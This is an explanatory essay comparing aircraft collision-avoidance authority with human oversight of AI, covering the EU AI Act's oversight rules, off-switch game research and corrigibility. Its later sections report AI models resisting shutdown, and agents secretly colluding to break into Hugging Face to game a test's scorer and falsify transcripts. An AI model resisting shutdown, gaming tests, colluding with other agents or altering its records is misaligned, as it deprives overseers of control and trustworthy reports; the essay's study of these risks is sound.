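ACAS should have authority only briefly, because it has an advantage over the controller only while there is too little time to use the controller's wider knowledge. If its authority continued after the aircraft had passed each other, the crew would stay off their clearance, perhaps in the way of a third aircraft, and the controller could do nothing. The original MCAS had no effective time limit. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but it could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch.

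Pilots cannot check an RA when it sounds, so they need published rules and test results to give them reason to trust ACAS beforehand, and training to teach them what to expect. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had to respond to a system they did not know existed. Incomplete testing can still be useful, but its gaps should be public. Ladkin could object to the lack of proofs for three-aircraft encounters because researchers had published what they had and had not proved.

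Crews report resolution advisories (RAs) afterwards, and researchers compare them with radar recordings. After Überlingen, engineers changed TCAS II so that version 7.1 can reverse an RA in similar encounters. Without such records, one crew may not learn what another discovered. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault and stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim, but they did not record the procedure or the stall warning in the aircraft's log, so the next crew took off without that information.

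People's reliance on the system needs monitoring too. Billings describes two accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, in which crews apparently failed to check that their aircraft were correctly set up for take-off, and the automatic warning that should have caught the mistake did not work. He suggests that crews had come to treat such backup warnings as their main protection. ICAO bans controllers from counting on ACAS, which guards against the same habit among them.

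The people in an encounter are badly placed to decide whose information is better, so the ranking should be agreed in advance. The Tupolev's crew could not compare the controller's radar picture with the data behind their RA, because they had access to neither. If they could have, they would hardly have needed an order from either source. Rules that leave the choice to the crew's "best judgement" therefore require a decision that the crew lack the information to make.

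The principle that authority should follow information is more useful to people who write procedures than to pilots. Procedure writers can study thousands of encounters, decide which source is usually better informed about a particular choice, and write a rule accordingly. The rule will sometimes favour the wrong source, for example when a controller can see an aircraft without a working transponder in the path an RA tells a crew to take. If such cases became common enough, the remedy would be to change the ranking or improve the equipment, because crews who tried to find the exceptions themselves would again be choosing separately which source to follow.

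## Who should have the last word when people oversee AI

The usual answer is that a person must always be able to override the machine. The European Union legally requires this of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in employment, education and migration. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's wording on human oversight as of 27 July 2026.

### What Article 14 requires

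A provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
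- interpret the output correctly
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

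These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) says the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish standards for providers to follow.

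The article relies heavily on the overseer's understanding. Pilots get a comparable understanding of ACAS from training and published tests. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on providers neglects two causes of automation bias, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of a bias. A warning in the manual would do little to help an overseer who has half a minute for each case.

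Article 14 mostly concerns whether people can override a system, not when they should. A pilot can physically ignore an RA, but the law normally forbids it. An organisation could treat a high-risk AI system the same way, by giving its staff a working override and strict instructions on when to use it. It is unclear how strict those instructions could be, since overseers must be able to decide against the system "in any particular situation".

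### When an overseer makes decisions worse

An overseer whose information is late or incomplete may make more mistakes than they correct. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The overseer catches 35 of the mistakes but also overturns 5 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, or about 48. That leaves about 63 wrong decisions instead of 50. To improve on the system, this overseer would have to overturn fewer than 3.7 per cent of the correct decisions.

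An overseer can help less when the system makes fewer mistakes. If it gets only 10 decisions wrong and the overseer catches the same share, they must overturn fewer than 0.7 per cent of the correct ones to prevent more mistakes than they add. This example uses invented figures and assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Oversight may still be worthwhile if the mistakes it catches are much more harmful than the ones it adds.

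The overseer may also take the blame for decisions they had no real chance to check. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the complaint that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once someone is reviewing the machine's output.

According to African Pilot (2026), the European and international pilots' associations go further, holding that people who answer for an outcome must keep a matching degree of control, so AI should remain a support tool and not become "an executive agent". Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports a similar concern about the gap between authority and responsibility in current aviation rules. Pritchett wants designers to coordinate human and machine roles explicitly instead of just dividing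 up functions.

Authority and responsibility can be matched, though, either by giving people more control or by no longer blaming them for what they could not control. Only the second is practical during an RA. For slower decisions, better displays can help. CANSO, the association of air traffic service providers, quotes a specialist who wants automation to show its assumptions and how reliable its data are, so that supervisors know when to override it.

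### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a machine would have reason to let a person switch it off. The paper responds to the argument that a machine pursuing almost any goal will avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth nothing to either of them. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her.

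If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, because her choice gives it information it lacked. She allows the action if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad.

For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks every bad action.

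Now suppose the human errs with probability *e*. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so

value of waiting = 6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, so it is worth waiting for a human even if they are wrong a third of the time.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the probability that the action is bad. If the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is more likely good than bad, the robot should wait whenever the human errs less often than the robot would by always acting.

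This makes overconfidence dangerous. Suppose the robot wrongly puts the probability that the action is good at 0.95, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it acts, although acting is actually worth 2 and waiting 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She allows an action worth *U* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a higher *β* means a less reliable human. If *β* is 5, she misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth 1 or −1 about 45 per cent of the time. This is a generous model of a controller with an out-of-date radar picture, because the controller's mistakes do not become rarer as the stakes rise.

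Some people should not be given a switch to turn an AI off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge whether the car is driving badly.

This game has no penalty for waiting. If the example included a penalty of 3, waiting would be worthwhile only if the human erred less than 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty above 4, waiting would not be worthwhile even if the human never erred. A resolution advisory (RA) is an extreme case, because waiting for the controller can use up the time in which the manoeuvre would work.

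### What the game assumes about the machine's aims

The result depends on the assumption that the robot in the game is designed to pursue what the human wants. Suppose the robot instead gets +10 for every completed action, whether or not the action is good for the human. Acting at once is then worth 10 to the robot, while waiting is worth at most 6, because a competent human will block four actions in ten. The robot does better by disabling the switch, and making the human more careful would not change that.

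Even with the right aim, the robot needs a suitable degree of uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a later version of the game and shows that if the human is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch working. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

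They also pointed out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds an objection by Carey, who showed that a robot with wrong initial beliefs about the human's values or rationality can still resist correction.

One response is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes built-in aims under which a machine accepts correction and shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the approach as lexicographic, meaning that a higher-ranked aim always prevails over a lower one instead of being weighed against it. Pilots likewise put a terrain warning ahead of an RA. But a proof that these aims make a machine accept correction covers only machines that have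 them, and engineers would still have to show that a trained system does.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. She knows which operating system version her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

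| | Code works only on version 1.0 | Code works only on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5, the computer crashes |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1, nothing happens | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer. If either could tell the other what they know, they would run only compatible code and average 2.

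Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone without loss, even if it doesn't know the whole situation. This is close to a mathematical version of the principle that authority should follow information. The result doesn't apply to an RA, because the controller and ACAS each have data the other lacks.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can counterintuitively make it optimal for the assistant to ask her less often. All of these results assume that the human and the assistant want the same thing. If the assistant's aims are in doubt, its greater knowledge is a reason for caution, because the human is less likely to notice if it acts against what she wants.

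### Whether a machine should disobey a mistaken order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a human who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot uses all her orders so far to estimate her preferences, then does what best fits that estimate, even if that means disobeying her latest order.

A robot that models the human correctly and makes the best use of her orders always does at least as well as a robot that obeys every order, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. That gain has to come from disobedience, because an obedient robot can never do better than its orders. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. It eventually gained more when the human was less rational, but it learned more slowly.

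The robot may do worse than an obedient one if its model leaves out something the human cares about. For example, a delivery robot might assume its owner cares only about saving time and battery power. If she orders it to take a longer route at night because the short one passes under her neighbours' windows, the robot will treat the order as a mistake and take the short route, since no balance between time and battery power makes the longer route best.

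Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations where the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did less harm, because those robots were more obedient and still learned to do better than one that always obeyed.

The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the robot obeyed its first ten orders and used them to check how often its own method would have followed a first order. With a correct model, this should happen nearly every time. If it happened less often, the robot treated its model as incomplete and went on obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they were not. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey,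 but that designers should meanwhile make them err towards obedience.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) is more optimistic about machines that infer people's preferences, and treats disobedience based on those inferences as a form of cooperation. But a robot whose model of those preferences is missing a feature would also classify its disobedience as cooperation.

ACAS leaves out important facts too, but its designers know which ones. Designers of a general-purpose AI system would find it much harder to list what the system's model of its users leaves out.

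### How present AI systems differ from ACAS

ACAS has a fixed aim that engineers have tested in advance. The evidence about current AI systems' aims is less reassuring, though some of it is weaker than it first appears. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen then-leading AI models. The researchers gave each model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

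The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining either how or why to shut down.

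Thorstad objects that this was a single study of a harmless task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But it does show that whether a model obeys can depend on how someone phrases the order, which is a serious flaw in a system that a person may have to stop quickly.

Today's AI systems can also do far more than ACAS. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, may spend days writing software and using other computers.

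The overseer may also have to rely on the agent's own record of what it did. In aviation, investigators can compare a pilot's report of an RA with radar recordings that neither the pilot nor ACAS controls. Reading an agent's record is a much weaker check if the agent can alter it.

### When coordination is the danger

At Überlingen, the crews failed to coordinate. *Danger of interactions between uncoordinated automated systems*, from the Académie de l'air et de l'espace, uses the accident to warn that ACAS and the controller's conflict alert can still lead to contradictory instructions. The accident is an imperfect example because the Zurich controller had no visual conflict alert that night. Connecting the two systems to avoid such contradictions would make them less independent.

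An intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows the opposite danger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the intrusion, which happened in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills. METR evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, helped it investigate. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the intrusion, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

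Together, the agents achieved things that none could have done alone. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. This was successful teamwork by the standard of the coordination argument, but the agents' shared aim was to defeat the test.

One ACAS unit can restrict another's choice of resolution advisory, but it cannot give it a different goal. The AI agents had no such limits on their messages, and their shared interest in a passing score conflicted with what the people running the test wanted.

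METR also found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the falsified parts were easy to notice, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly concerned with the automatic scorer.

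The investigation mainly covered one week, and the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. People overseeing AI may therefore depend on other AI systems, which also need checking, to learn what happened.

### Authority to stop and authority to proceed

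Giving someone the last word can mean letting them stop an action or letting them go ahead with one. The difference matters most when a mistake could do far more harm than the action could do good.

The action in the worked example has a 0.6 probability of being good, in which case it is worth +10. Suppose the human and the machine judge it separately, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the average value under three rules.

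| Who can let the action go ahead | If a bad action costs 10 | If a bad action costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 5.18 | −1.66 |
| Only the human | 5.00 | 1.40 |
| Both must agree | 4.82 | 4.46 |

If a bad action does only as much harm as a good one does good, the rule makes little difference. If it does ten times as much harm, letting either side stop the action is much better. This advantage depends on the human and the machine making their mistakes independently. If the human relied entirely on the machine's account and always made the same mistakes, requiring both to agree would be worth only 1.40, no better than a single check.

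A resolution advisory (RA) interrupts a clearance without replacing the controller's plan for the flight, so it is more like a power to stop than a power to proceed. The precedent therefore supports letting a machine briefly interrupt a human plan to prevent harm, but it offers little support for letting a machine continue its own plan after a person has told it to stop.

There is an awkward exception when a controller tells a crew to stop climbing during a "climb" resolution advisory (RA). The crew must keep climbing, so the automated advisory overrides a human order to stop. But an aircraft cannot halt in the air, and levelling off may itself cause the collision.

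A right to stop an AI system is therefore only useful if stopping is safe. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three conditions from work by Carey and Everitt: the system shuts down when asked, keeps the human informed enough to know when to ask, and does no harm by shutting down. Article 14 likewise calls for a halt "in a safe state". Designers have to work out that state in advance. An AI system moving a hospital's records to a new database, for example, might have to finish copying the current record and leave the originals in place.

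Thorstad suggests requiring a machine to shut down only in particular circumstances, partly because a machine built to accept shutdown everywhere may perform worse. In aviation, whether a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller also depends on the circumstances. But someone has to decide whether the circumstances apply. If the machine decides, a person can shut it down only when it determines that they do.

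### Where machines should come first and where people should

Letting a machine overrule a person is easiest to defend when the machine's function is narrow, fast and well tested, when it must act before a person could assess the situation, and when a needless intervention would usually do little harm. ACAS comes close to meeting these conditions, and would do so even if its designers had used AI to develop it.

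Bianco, a former FAA air traffic manager, argues in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* against treating AI in aviation safety as a question for the future. He explains that engineers developed the logic of ACAS X by mathematical optimisation, which produced a table of the best advisory for each situation. He attributes its acceptance to its role as a last resort with authority limited in scope and time, its dependence on other aircraft having transponders, and about 15 years of research, testing and approval. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) reports that researchers have run ACAS X through millions of simulated near misses.

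Bianco overstates how settled the matter is. He says ACAS X has been operating on commercial aircraft for years, but the NTSB reported in 2026 that no aircraft was yet using ACAS Xa in service. He also says it acts only after other safeguards have failed, but most European resolution advisories occur while separation is still intact. His argument about limited authority does not depend on either claim. But a fixed table of advisories is very different from a general-purpose agent, so trust in the first does not justify trust in the second just because both are called AI.

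A closer parallel is an automatic monitor that cuts off an agent's network access when the agent goes beyond its permitted task. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, nearly ten a minute, which was too many for one person to review as they arrived. A monitor could cut off access first and let a person restore it later. It would need its own source of data, because agents that could edit its evidence could also disable the protection.

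The case for human precedence is stronger for broader decisions. Nobody has verified the aims of a general-purpose agent as thoroughly as engineers have tested ACAS, and the agent's model of what people want may omit something important. People are also better able to notice a danger that the designers never considered. An unnecessary human order to stop usually causes some delay and lost work, but a machine that wrongly ignores a stop order may cause irreversible damage.

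The case for giving people the last word is weaker if the overseer is incompetent or sees only what the machine reports. The overseer also needs time to understand the situation, which designers can often provide. An agent that is about to delete a database can usually wait for a person to review the decision, whereas an aircraft 25 seconds from a collision cannot wait for the controller.
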